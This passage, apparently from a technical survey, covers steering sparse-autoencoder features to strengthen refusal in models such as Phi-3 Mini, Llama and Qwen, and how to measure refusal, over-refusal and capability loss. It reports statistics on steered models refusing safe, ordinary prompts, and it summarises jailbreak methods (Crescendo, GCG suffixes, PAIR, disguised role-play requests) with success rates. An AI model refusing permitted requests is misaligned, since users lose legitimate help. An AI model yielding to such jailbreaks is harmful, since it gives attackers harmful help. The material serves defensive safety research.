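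If we run the encoder again on (8, 5), we get (7, 3, 4.8). Chemistry has gone from 4 to 7, and the question feature has switched on, although we edited neither. With more features than coordinates, the decoder vectors can't all be perpendicular, so moving the activation along one of them also moves it along others. Later layers receive only the activation, not the code. In a real model, two features usually overlap much less than this, but there are tens of thousands of features.

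### Four ways to choose the feature

The method that takes the least work is to look at which features are active during a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini for a Molotov cocktail manual, recorded its refusal, and found 52 features active on at least two tokens. They then clamped each one at 12 and counted refusals on a sample of 250 WildGuard prompts.

That second step was essential, because most features that are active while a model refuses evidently don't make it refuse. Without steering, the model refused 57.5% of the unsafe prompts. Only eight of the 52 features raised this rate above 60%, and 39 either didn't change it or lowered it. The best feature raised it to 97%, and the worst, which proved to be about philosophy, lowered it to 34%.

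A second method compares each feature's average strength on harmful and harmless prompts. This is difference-in-means applied to the sparse code, and it has the same weakness, since topic and phrasing also differ between the two sets. However, researchers can inspect the top features one by one and discard those that concern only a topic. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this method as a baseline on a small Qwen model. Features were ranked by the difference between disguised harmful requests and matched safe ones, and the top-ranked features were suppressed. Harmful answers fell from 90% to 65%, but explicit refusals also fell, from 3.7% to 2.3%, and 19% of the outputs were unusable text. These features were evidently involved in answering harmful requests, but suppressing them didn't produce refusals.

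One could also compute the refusal direction first and look for the feature whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. Once the refusal direction and the decoder vectors are available, this needs no further runs of the model. In a space with thousands of coordinates, two random vectors have a cosine very close to zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 would be unusually high. However, any flaw in the refusal direction also affects the search. If the direction mixes refusal with the style of the harmful prompts, the best match may be a feature for that style. Also, the closer the match, the less clamping the feature differs from steering with the refusal direction itself.

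The fourth method chooses features by their effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each feature two scores. Both begin with the logit lens, which passes a feature's decoder vector straight to the model's final step to find the 20 tokens it would make most likely.

The input score measures whether the feature responds to those same tokens, as the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear among the 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and find which of the 20 now ranks highest as the next token. If r is that token's rank, p its probability and V the vocabulary size, they compute (1 − r/V)p and subtract its value without steering. This takes one or two runs of the model per feature and no labelled data.

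Features rarely had both high input scores and high output scores. In two Gemma 2 models, high input scores were common in the first half of the network, where output scores were close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. Dropping features with low output scores roughly doubled how often steered text contained the intended words, while dropping the same number at random made no significant difference.

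The paper's headline gain of two to three times depends on the baseline. On AxBench, a public test of steering methods, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the result from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at a later one. These are 1.9 and 1.2 times the scores of the unfiltered features in the same experiment. The gain reaches about three times only against the lower SAE scores that AxBench originally published.

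### Why a feature that detects a topic may not change behaviour

An SAE feature has an encoder row, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the activation. People usually name a feature after the text that activates it, so the name describes only when the feature is active. The effect of amplifying the feature on the model's behavior depends on the decoder vector and on how later layers process it.

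In one example from Arad and colleagues, an early feature in Gemma is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Mild amplification had no effect, while strong amplification made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it after the words "She saw", the model described a girl whose hair was a mess.

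Amplifying a feature for a dangerous subject may not be enough to make a model refuse. A feature for weapons will be active on a request for Molotov cocktail instructions, and amplifying it makes the later layers treat the text as being more about weapons. But chat models answer many questions about weapons, such as those on history or law. Refusal presumably depends on a combination, such as a dangerous subject together with a request for instructions. Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal is consistent with this, since a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

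Arad and colleagues tested concepts that have obvious words attached, not refusal, and I would expect their score to transfer poorly.

A feature that makes the word "sorry" more likely would score well even if it only changed how answers begin. The feature that worked best in Phi-3 Mini sits after the sixth of 32 layers. Features at a similar depth in Gemma had almost no direct effect on the next word, so the Phi-3 feature probably works through later layers. A slower but safer test for refusal is to amplify each candidate and count refusals, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

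### The experiment on Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues took the feature that increased refusals the most and clamped it at 12 on every prompt. The model then refused 96.02% of WildGuard's unsafe prompts, up from 58.33%. Many of these prompts hide the request in a role-play or hypothetical scenario. The model also refused 68.36% of WildGuard's safe prompts, up from 6.03%. Its MMLU score fell from 68.80% to 35.98%, and its GSM8K score fell from 82.50% to 35.56%.

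They also tried a milder setting of 10, the system prompt described earlier, and attention steering. Attention steering makes some of the model's attention heads give more weight to a highlighted part of the prompt. In this case, 64 heads gave more weight to the safety instructions in the system prompt. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Setting | Unsafe WildGuard refused | Safe WildGuard refused | Safe XSTest refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
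|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 71.5 | 56.3 | 63.8 | 69.1 |
| Best feature at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Best feature at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Second feature at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 34.4 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
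| Both features at 12 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 69.6 | 26.0 | 53.2 | 8.3 |

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 12 added only about five points of correct refusals, but it increased over-refusal on WildGuard by 28 points and lowered scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. The researchers recommend 10 for balanced use and 12 only where safety takes precedence.

Attention steering and the feature at 10 produced nearly the same rate of correct refusals. The feature caused less over-refusal than attention steering on both tests and did slightly better on MMLU and GSM8K, but worse on TruthfulQA. The system prompt added the fewest refusals on WildGuard.

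O'Brien and colleagues chose their main feature because it increased refusals the most. Without steering, the model refused unsafe WildGuard prompts 52 percentage points more often than safe ones. Amplifying the main feature narrowed this gap to 50 points at a setting of 10 and to 28 at 12, so the model refused more but was no better at choosing what to refuse. The second feature widened the gap to 60 points and preserved most of the model's ability in mathematics. A selection rule that also penalised over-refusal would have favoured the second feature, so the paper's headline losses partly reflect the choice of feature.

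### Attacks over several turns and automated attacks

The team also tested Crescendo, an attack in which another model starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. Across five topics, the average success rate fell from 56% without steering to 43% at a setting of 10 and 33% at 12. The system prompt reduced it to 29%.

These averages are unreliable. In a separate run for the attention-steering experiments, the model with a system prompt and no steering gave in 71% of the time, although its refusal rates on WildGuard and XSTest were identical to those in the first run. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. The two runs seem to use the same setup, yet they differ by 42 points, which is more than the 23 points by which steering the feature at 12 lowered the average.

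The most encouraging result, reported in the appendix, is for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attacks, which append a string optimised to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. Clamping the two best features together at only 4 cut the success rate of these attacks from 54% to 13%. MMLU fell by three points and GSM8K rose by two. However, the strings were optimised against the unsteered model, and an attacker who knew about the steering could optimise against that too.

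Setting the best feature to a low value of 6 did little against PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewording a request until another complies. The attack succeeded 91% of the time without steering and 82% of the time with the feature at 6. Raising the feature to 12 cut the success rate to 10%, but that setting also severely damages the model's performance in mathematics.

### What happened to accuracy

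The steered model scored lower because it answered test questions incorrectly, not because it refused them. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals and found none. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than any other, although the correct answers were spread almost evenly over the four letters.

Accuracy fell in every subject, including those unrelated to harm. In high school world history it dropped from 81% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and in marketing it dropped from 89% to 41%. College mathematics fell only five points, but it started at 35%, just ten points above guessing.

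Anthropic research in Transformer Circuits Thread describes one way that a refusal feature could cause wrong answers without any refusal. When a model made errors under what the research calls "harm pressure", features that detect harm in the text interacted with a refusal feature as the model looked back for the answer, and together they reduced its attention to the correct one. Turning down that single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Clamping a refusal feature on every token might have a similar effect in Phi-3 Mini, but most MMLU questions contain nothing harmful to activate the harm-detecting features, so this interaction could explain at most some of the wrong answers.

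O'Brien and colleagues amplified the philosophy feature from their original list of 52 to test whether the damage was specific to refusal. The model brought up Kant when asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, and it credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Benchmark accuracy also fell, in some cases more than with the refusal feature. They conclude that the losses come from feature steering in general rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. One other feature is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it does show that features unrelated to safety can cause this kind of damage.

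They also tried multiplying the refusal feature's strength instead of clamping it, hoping to avoid affecting unrelated text. Multiplying by 100 raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 22% to 33% but did not change refusals of the unsafe ones. Multiplying by 500 cut MMLU accuracy to 1.8%, far below chance, which suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers. Since multiplying an inactive feature has no effect, the feature must be weakly active on ordinary exam questions too.

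### The same method on Llama

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, with a new SAE and feature search. At a setting of 2.5, the refusal rate rose from 59.8% to 80.0% on unsafe WildGuard prompts and from 3.1% to 11.9% on safe ones. MMLU scores fell from 68.0% to 59.1%, and GSM8K scores fell from 78.9% to 60.7%.

The paper reports over-refusal on XSTest at this setting as 60.65% in the main results but as 8.00%, the same as without steering, in the fuller results in the appendix. The 60.65% is almost certainly a copying error, because it is identical to the GSM8K score in the same row. If 8.00% is correct, the Llama results look considerably better than those for Phi-3 Mini.

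Steering looks better still at lower settings. At 1.5, the model refused 72.8% of the unsafe prompts and 6.9% of the safe ones. Compared with no steering, MMLU was 2.4 points lower and GSM8K was slightly higher. But at higher settings GSM8K fell abruptly, from 60.7% at 2.5 to 7.1% at 3.0, while refusals of unsafe prompts rose by two points. Anyone using this method needs to test reasoning at the exact setting they plan to use, because results at a slightly lower one could be badly misleading.

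The choice of feature can greatly affect accuracy even when refusal rates are similar. At a steering strength of 3.0, two Llama features produced nearly equal rates of correct refusal on WildGuard (81% and 82%), but TruthfulQA accuracy was 24% with one and 60% with the other.

### A random feature as a control

Strong steering in any direction could conceivably make a model refuse more. He, Wang and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on two small chat models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained the SAEs on educational web text and chose the layer with Arditi and colleagues' method. They then tried each feature that was active on at least five tokens of a refusal to help with hacking, and kept the most effective one. To steer, they added a multiple of that feature's decoder vector at every token except the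 first.

Whether refusals increase depends on which feature is amplified. On the 4-billion-parameter model, amplifying the chosen feature raised the refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts from 69% to 95%, while amplifying a random feature lowered it to 2%. On the harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues assembled, the rate rose from 76% to 93% with the chosen feature and fell to 1% with the random one. The 1.7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

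The effect of the random feature is less clear. The researchers counted a refusal whenever the output contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a model that complied and a model that wrote gibberish would both score zero. They think the random feature disrupted the model indiscriminately, which fits their finding that refusals rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero as they steered more strongly along the chosen feature. They didn't measure knowledge or reasoning after steering, so the chosen feature may have damaged the model as well.

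Over-refusal was also substantial. On the larger model, refusals of safe prompts rose more than refusals of unsafe ones in all three test sets. On XSTest, they rose by 48 points for safe prompts and 27 for unsafe ones. The smaller model did better on the same test, with increases of 5 points for safe prompts and 17 for unsafe ones. However, more refusals of safe prompts counted as success in this study, because the aim was to show that the feature controls refusal at all.

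### Suppressing harmful features as well

Ding and colleagues argue that amplifying refusal is not enough when a disguised request has already led the model toward a harmful answer. Their method, REINS, therefore adjusts two groups of features at once.

REINS finds the first group separately for each prompt. The unsteered model begins an answer that the user never sees, and REINS takes up to the first 32 tokens. It estimates how much each feature contributed to those tokens by multiplying the feature's strength by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the tokens are to that feature. On the main model, REINS then sets the top 12 features to zero while the model writes its real answer.

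The second group is the same for every prompt. To select it, Ding and colleagues took each feature's average strength on 16 example refusals and subtracted the higher of its averages on ordinary and harmful answers. This filters out features that are active in all assistant answers. Two features were enough for the main model, and REINS strengthens them only for the first eight tokens of the answer. The selection method resembles the second one above, but it compares kinds of answers rather than kinds of prompts.

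For their main test, they wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as, for example, work on a novel or a security exercise, each with a safe counterpart. They held out 300 of these for evaluation. With REINS, harmful answers from Qwen3.5-4B-Base fell from 90.3% to 26.3%, and clear refusals rose from 3.7% to 63.7%. Only 2.7% of outputs were unusable, so the model was mostly refusing rather than breaking down. Of the method's two halves, suppression alone led mainly to harmless answers that weren't refusals, while strengthening refusal alone left many harmful answers.

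How much performance fell depended heavily on the test. On a panel of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.4% on those from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 40.0% to 35.1% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ding and colleagues call this a moderate reduction. The drop was larger on MT-Bench, which grades written answers in a conversation, where the score fell from 7.25 to 3.15. The share of prompts on which the model followed formatting instructions exactly fell from 42% to 21%, and refusals of the safe counterparts rose from 3.7% to 22.3%. Nearly all of these losses disappeared when REINS acted only on prompts that a detector had flagged, so the method needs that detector to be usable.

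REINS doesn't show that its approach beats that of O'Brien and colleagues. The baseline it labels with their name suppresses features found by contrasting prompts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature. The starting point was also very different. Qwen3.5-4B-Base has not been trained as a chat assistant, and the researchers had revised their test prompts until it complied with most of them. On Gemma 3 1B, the one chat model they steered, the gains were smaller. Harmful answers fell from 82% to 52%, refusals rose from 3% to 21%, and unusable outputs rose from 0.3% to 8%.

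## Checking whether refusal really improved

When a steered model gives fewer harmful answers, it may be refusing more, or it may have lost the ability to write a usable answer to anything. To find out which, researchers need a reliable label for each output. They usually search for refusal phrases, run a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe, or run a classifier that checks whether the answer did what the request asked. Each method mislabels some outputs in different ways, and steering can make those errors more common.

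### Three ways to score an answer

In this example, banana bread is a forbidden subject and someone asks for a recipe. The table lists five possible answers and the label each method would probably assign to each one.

| Answer | Phrase search | Unsafe-text classifier | Completion classifier | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with baking." | Refusal | Safe | Not completed | Refusal |
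| "Banana oven the the flour oven oven" | Compliance | Unsafe | Not completed | Broken text |
| "Baking rewards patience and good ingredients." | Compliance | Safe | Not completed | No refusal, no help |
| "I'm sorry your last loaf burned. Mash three bananas..." (full recipe) | Refusal | Unsafe | Completed | Compliance |
| "You need bananas, flour, eggs and sugar. I'm sorry, I can't continue." | Refusal | Unsafe | Not completed | Partial answer, then refusal |

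Phrase search takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it does badly here. Röttger and colleagues found a real case like the fourth answer. They asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, and their phrase search counted the helpful reply as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". It also missed refusals in unfamiliar wording. By hand count, a Mistral model with a safety prompt fully refused 87.5% of their unsafe prompts, but the phrase search counted only 67%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

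The errors are worse when researchers treat every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword rule agreed with expert labels on 62% of answers and wrongly counted 53.2% of failed attacks as successes. A GPT-4 judge agreed with the experts on 92% of answers and miscounted 4.8% of failed attacks. Recent reasoning models are even harder to score with phrase rules because, according to *Refusal Steering* (2025), they may evade a question with propaganda instead of an apology.

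*SCANS* (2024), a paper on steering to reduce over-refusal, however, found that phrase search closely matched the judgments of three human raters on two older models. Steering seemed to make the refusals more formulaic, so a list of phrases covered them well. Phrase search may therefore be adequate for a model whose refusals someone has already read, but it can't detect broken text.

An unsafe-text classifier can flag the garbled second answer because of its vocabulary, and it can miss a harmful answer written in neutral language. *CRaFT* (2026) reports that when steering is strong, Llama Guard 4 sometimes flags text with no usable harmful content. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of harmful answers a safety judge missed could rise by up to 24 percentage points when only the style of the answers changed.

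A completion classifier reads the request together with the answer. The one from HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, gives a yes or no. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, use a graded score instead:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. The remark about patience might get 0 for specific and 0.5 for convincing, for a total of 0.25. The partial recipe is harder to score. A yes-or-no classifier has to put it entirely in one category, and a graded one gives it zero if it treats the closing apology as a refusal.

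Souly and colleagues compared these approaches with the median score of five human raters on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase search overestimated harm by 0.48 on average, while OpenAI's moderation filter underestimated it by 0.16. The HarmBench classifier and their own both averaged within about 0.01 of the human scores, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel in these averages.

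A newer comparison also supports checking whether an answer completes the request. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six evaluators on human-labelled answers. The best one splits a request into smaller questions and scores each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of a mixed set, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench, though its developers also built that dataset, which may have helped it. On a second set without any outright refusals, about a third of the answers that the *JailbreakBench* (2024) judge flagged as harmful were not harmful, so even a judge that is given the request needs checking.

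### The coherence gate

A coherence gate is a rule that counts an output as harmful compliance only if the text is also coherent. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, used one to compare dense and sparse steering at matched strength. For the output to prompt x, let J(x) be the judge's label and C(x) the result of the coherence check. Then

harmful compliance(x) = 1 if J(x) = unsafe and C(x) = coherent, and 0 otherwise.

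Their software checks coherence without a language model, by measuring the output's length, the variety of its words, the share of its characters that are letters, and how often short word sequences repeat. "Banana oven the the flour oven oven" would probably fail because of its repetition. These checks take little compute and are consistent, but they measure only surface features of the text, so a fluent paragraph on the wrong subject passes and a correct answer that is mostly numbers might fail.

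The gate was designed for experiments that weaken refusal, where broken text can inflate the count of harmful answers. In experiments that strengthen refusal, the gate alone scores broken text as zero harmful compliance, the same as a refusal, so a model that writes only gibberish gets a perfect safety score.

In *SafeSteer* (2025), steering Llama 3 8B reduced unsafe answers to requests about physical harm from 80% to zero, but the coherence score also fell from 2.93 to 1.95, and the helpfulness score halved. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore have come from less coherent writing. Evaluations can account for this by counting a refusal only if it is coherent and reporting incoherent outputs as a separate category.

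### What a second judge can reveal

Luo and colleagues scored the same outputs with both a small Llama Guard model, which labels text safe or unsafe, and the HarmBench classifier, which checks whether the output completes the request. They compared these judges on outputs from steering that weakened refusal, so the comparison shows how well the judges score harmful and damaged text, not how well steering protects a model.

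For one sparse intervention on Gemma 2 2B, the harmful compliance rate was 0.477 when judged by Llama Guard but 0.008 when judged by HarmBench. Both rates already included the coherence gate, so the gate had not removed the discrepancy. For dense steering on the same model, the rates were 0.423 with Llama Guard and 0.363 with HarmBench. The choice of judge therefore reversed the comparison, since the rate for sparse steering was slightly higher than for dense steering under Llama Guard and much lower under HarmBench.

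The two judges gave mostly similar rates on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gap reached 0.12 for strong dense steering, but both judges ranked the methods in the same order at each matched strength. They also gave similar rates on Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompts came from the same source as the 2B model's, so the prompts are unlikely to explain why the judges disagreed on the 2B model. HarmBench is probably more accurate on the 2B model, because the sparse intervention also badly damaged that model's mathematics. But this evidence is indirect, since the researchers did not label any of the 2B outputs by hand.

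They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each flag 30 of 100 answers, including 20 that both flag. They agree on those 20 and on the 60 that neither flags, so their observed agreement is 0.80. If each flagged 30 answers at random, they would both flag an answer 9% of the time and both clear it 49% of the time, for a chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

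Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when harmful answers are rare. If two judges each flag five of 100 answers and never flag the same one, they agree on 90% of the answers, but kappa is slightly below zero.

Kappa was 0.01 for the disputed 2B outputs, compared with 0.38 to 0.65 on the 9B model. The two judges' rates, 0.477 and 0.008, were so far apart that kappa would have been below 0.02 even if Llama Guard had flagged every output that HarmBench flagged. Kappa therefore adds little to the two rates here. It is more useful when two judges have similar rates, because they could still be flagging different answers.

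Other studies suggest that harmful compliance is harder to score than refusal. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two large language models judge outputs from 21 open models. The judges agreed well on over-refusal, with a kappa of 0.85, but the correlation between their harmful compliance rates was 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B on one test, those rates were 0.11% and 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that included disclaimers or gave indirect help. Someone strengthening refusal may therefore be able to measure the increase in over-refusal more precisely than the drop in harmful compliance.

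Judges can disagree about how often responses are harmful and still agree on which method works best. In *ALTSTEER*'s tests on Llama 3.1, one judge found harmful content in 7.7% of responses and another in 15.8%, but both ranked the same method first. The reversal on Gemma 2 2B shows that such agreement isn't guaranteed.

### Reading a sample by hand

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four automated judges matched human labels only slightly better than chance on outputs from models under attack. On some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but wrong. The result overstates how often judges fail in ordinary use, because another judge had already flagged every output as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. But it is still relevant to steering, because strong steering, like these attacks, produces odd text that is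 rare in the judges' training data.

Luo and colleagues read 101 outputs from the 9B model. Thirty came from a very strong sparse intervention, and Llama Guard had labelled them unsafe while the coherence gate had labelled them incoherent. All 30 were degenerate text, not meaningful harmful answers. Llama Guard had labelled another 30 sparse outputs unsafe, and the gate had labelled them coherent. Of these, 25 were truly harmful.

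This supports the gate, but the sample is small. Even with no errors in 30 outputs, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. Where 25 of 30 answers were harmful, the true share could be between roughly two thirds and over 90%. One person assigned all the labels, and the researchers describe the audit as a sanity check, not a blinded study.

Reading the outputs that a classifier labels as refusals is just as important in a study of stronger refusal. Reviewers can label each output as refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance or incoherent, as in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). In that study, the WildGuard classifier mislabelled many refusals as compliance but made few errors in the other direction. A judge with this bias would understate a real improvement in refusal.

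### Four kinds of prompt

Even a perfect judge gives a misleading answer if the prompts are too narrow. Refusal needs testing on four kinds.

Plainly harmful prompts test whether the model still refuses what it should. Most chat models already refuse nearly all of them, so steering can't raise the refusal rate much, but a drop in that rate would be a clear warning.

Testing with disguised harmful prompts shows whether steering adds any protection. In *AdaSteer* (2025), a method that adjusts steering strength for each prompt, the unsteered Llama 3.1 8B resisted between 0% and 67% of attacks, depending on the type of disguise. An average over several types can therefore hide one that still works every time.

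Prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as those in XSTest, measure over-refusal where it is most likely. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) offers a newer set of 580 safe and unsafe prompts and also counts partial refusals. Including several wordings of each request helps, because testing each prompt on its own can't show whether a small rewording would turn an answer into a refusal, as *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out.

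Most prompts are about ordinary topics, such as recipes or spreadsheets, so over-refusal on them affects far more users than a high refusal rate on trick questions does. Arditi and colleagues' yoga example shows that steering can make a model refuse such prompts.

Across different models, the refusal rate on harmless prompts is a poor guide to the refusal rate on harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models and found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance. On a test of borderline requests, Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the toxic ones. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that steering a single model harder often raises both refusal rates.

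### More refusals, but a worse model

The following counts are invented. A team tests a model on 100 prompts of each kind, before and after steering, and a careful reader labels every output.

| Prompts | Refused before | Answered before | Broken before | Refused after | Answered after | Broken after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 96 | 4 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Harmful but disguised | 55 | 45 | 0 | 75 | 10 | 15 |
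| Harmless but alarming | 10 | 90 | 0 | 40 | 55 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 99 | 0 | 12 | 82 | 6 |

Steering raised refusals of harmful prompts from 151 to 172 out of 200 and cut harmful answers from 49 to 10. Of the 39 harmful answers that disappeared, only 21 became refusals, and the other 18 became broken text. Answers to harmless prompts also fell from 189 to 137, so reporting only the results on refusals and harmful answers would make the method look more successful than it was.

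The loss is larger in real use because harmful requests are rare. Suppose the model receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 9,800 are ordinary, 100 are harmless but alarming, and 100 are harmful, split evenly between the two kinds. Steering would prevent about 20 harmful answers a day and lose about 1,700 useful ones, or 87 useful answers for each harmful one prevented. That loss might be acceptable if the harmful answers were extremely dangerous. Röttger and colleagues consider some over-refusal reasonable when it makes a model significantly safer. But users of most assistants would find the steered model much worse.

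### A minimum set of measurements

A study that claims to have strengthened refusal should report at least the following, on the same prompts with and without steering:

- The shares of coherent refusals, partial refusals, answers and broken outputs for each of the four kinds of prompt. With 100 prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small improvements need larger sets.
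- Harmful compliance on both harmful sets, with a coherence gate and two different judges. At least one judge should read the request as well as the answer. The study should give both rates and their kappa.
- Human labels for a random sample of steered outputs, plus extra cases where the judges disagree. At least two people should label them without knowing which method produced each output.
- The accuracy of answers to ordinary prompts. In one of Luo and colleagues' control tests, refusals of harmless requests stayed near 1% while accuracy on school mathematics fell from 70% to 38%.

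## Measuring the cost to knowledge and reasoning

Published estimates of how much accuracy a model loses when steered range from almost none to half. Some of this variation reflects real differences in steering strength, method and model. But a control experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that the choice of test can matter just as much.

Setting the strengths of 1,600 randomly chosen sparse features to zero in Gemma 2 9B, about a tenth of the dictionary, lowered MMLU accuracy only from 69.2% to 68.1% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 70.0% to 38.3%. Testing only on MMLU would have made the intervention look harmless. The tests used about 1,500 MMLU questions and 300 GSM8K problems, so the MMLU drop is well within the noise and the GSM8K drop is far outside it.

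In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 models that contained backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger). They gave the same warning, having found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian steered models that were writing summaries, and found that strong steering consistently led to repetition and invented facts. They point out that most earlier research on steering vectors relied on multiple-choice questions and toy tasks, so much of the reassuring evidence comes from tests that detect this kind of damage poorly.

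### Why worked answers break first

A model usually answers an MMLU question with one token, the letter of an option. If the correct letter is much more probable than the others, steering can narrow the gap considerably without changing the answer. A GSM8K solution may run to a hundred tokens or more, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so an error in an intermediate result usually makes the final answer wrong.

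Under steering, Luo and colleagues' model kept 98% of its original accuracy on MMLU but only 55% on GSM8K. A small error rate per step could account for both results. If steering leaves each step of a solution intact with probability q, all n steps stay intact with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.98, that probability is 98% for a one-step answer and about 55% for a 30-step answer. This is only a rough picture, because real steps aren't independent and models sometimes catch their own mistakes.

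The measured cost also depends on which tokens are steered. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at the last token only. Each new token becomes the last one as the model writes, so a long answer is steered many times, while an MMLU question is steered only once. MMLU scores stayed flat at every strength they tried. When they steered all the tokens, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They had planned to use MMLU as their main measure of cost, but switched to GSM8K.

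Guessing also makes multiple-choice losses look smaller than they are. If a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its score is K + (1 − K)/4, so K = (score − 0.25)/0.75. O'Brien and colleagues' strongest single-feature setting cut Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score roughly in half, from 68.8% to 36.0%. By this formula, the share of answers the model knew fell from 58% to 15%, a loss of three quarters.

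Steering can harm factual knowledge more than reasoning. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering that makes models judge an argument by its logical form and ignore whether its content is believable. Factual knowledge fell sharply, while formal logic was often better preserved. This makes sense for a vector that suppresses content, and it means that neither a mathematics test nor a knowledge test can replace the other.

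### Strength, method and model size

When two studies disagree about how much steering harms knowledge and reasoning, the first thing to compare is how strongly they steered. Luo and colleagues also amplified refusal features in Gemma 2 9B to make it safer. GSM8K accuracy fell from 70% to 51% at a relative perturbation of 0.24, to 27% at 0.36, and to 4% at 0.47. A paper that reported only one of these settings could describe the loss as serious or nearly total, depending on the setting.

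In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and further training, on two Gemma 2 models. They steered towards hundreds of ordinary concepts and measured the side effects on knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and fluency, among other things. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect, so a small side effect is only meaningful alongside a measurement of how much the behaviour changed. To account for this, Bhandari and Wade find the steering strength that produces a set fraction of the largest change in behaviour, usually half, and measure the side effects at that strength. Steering sentiment in uncompressed models this way lowered GSM8K scores by 2 to 5 points.

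The choice of steering method can affect knowledge and reasoning scores as much as the steering strength does. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three methods on Llama 3.3 70B, each at the strength its authors considered suitable for use. When steering towards honesty, one method stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered MMLU score, another lost about 13, and the third lost about 16. The third lost only 4 points when steering towards compassion. The paper attributes this difference to the method's honesty threshold, which puts ordinary tokens on the dishonest side in this model, so the method corrects text that needs no correction. A refusal method with a badly placed threshold could fail in the same way.

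Steering may do more damage to small models. In experiments that weakened refusal, Luo and colleagues compared sparse and dense interventions at equal perturbation. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the sparse intervention left GSM8K accuracy 44 to 50 points lower than the dense one. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the gap at the highest strength was 9 to 12 points, depending on how they applied the dense intervention. However, the two experiments also used different layers and prompt sources, and the 16-point loss on Llama 3.3 70B shows that size doesn't necessarily protect a model.

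To find the cause of a drop in benchmark scores, it helps to change the steering strength, the vector and the choice of tokens one at a time. If the drop disappears at a slightly lower strength, the original strength was too high. If it persists at every strength that changes the model's behaviour, the vector or the choice of tokens is a more likely cause. If scores drop on GSM8K but not on MMLU, it is worth reading the model's worked answers.

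### Lower scores without lost ability

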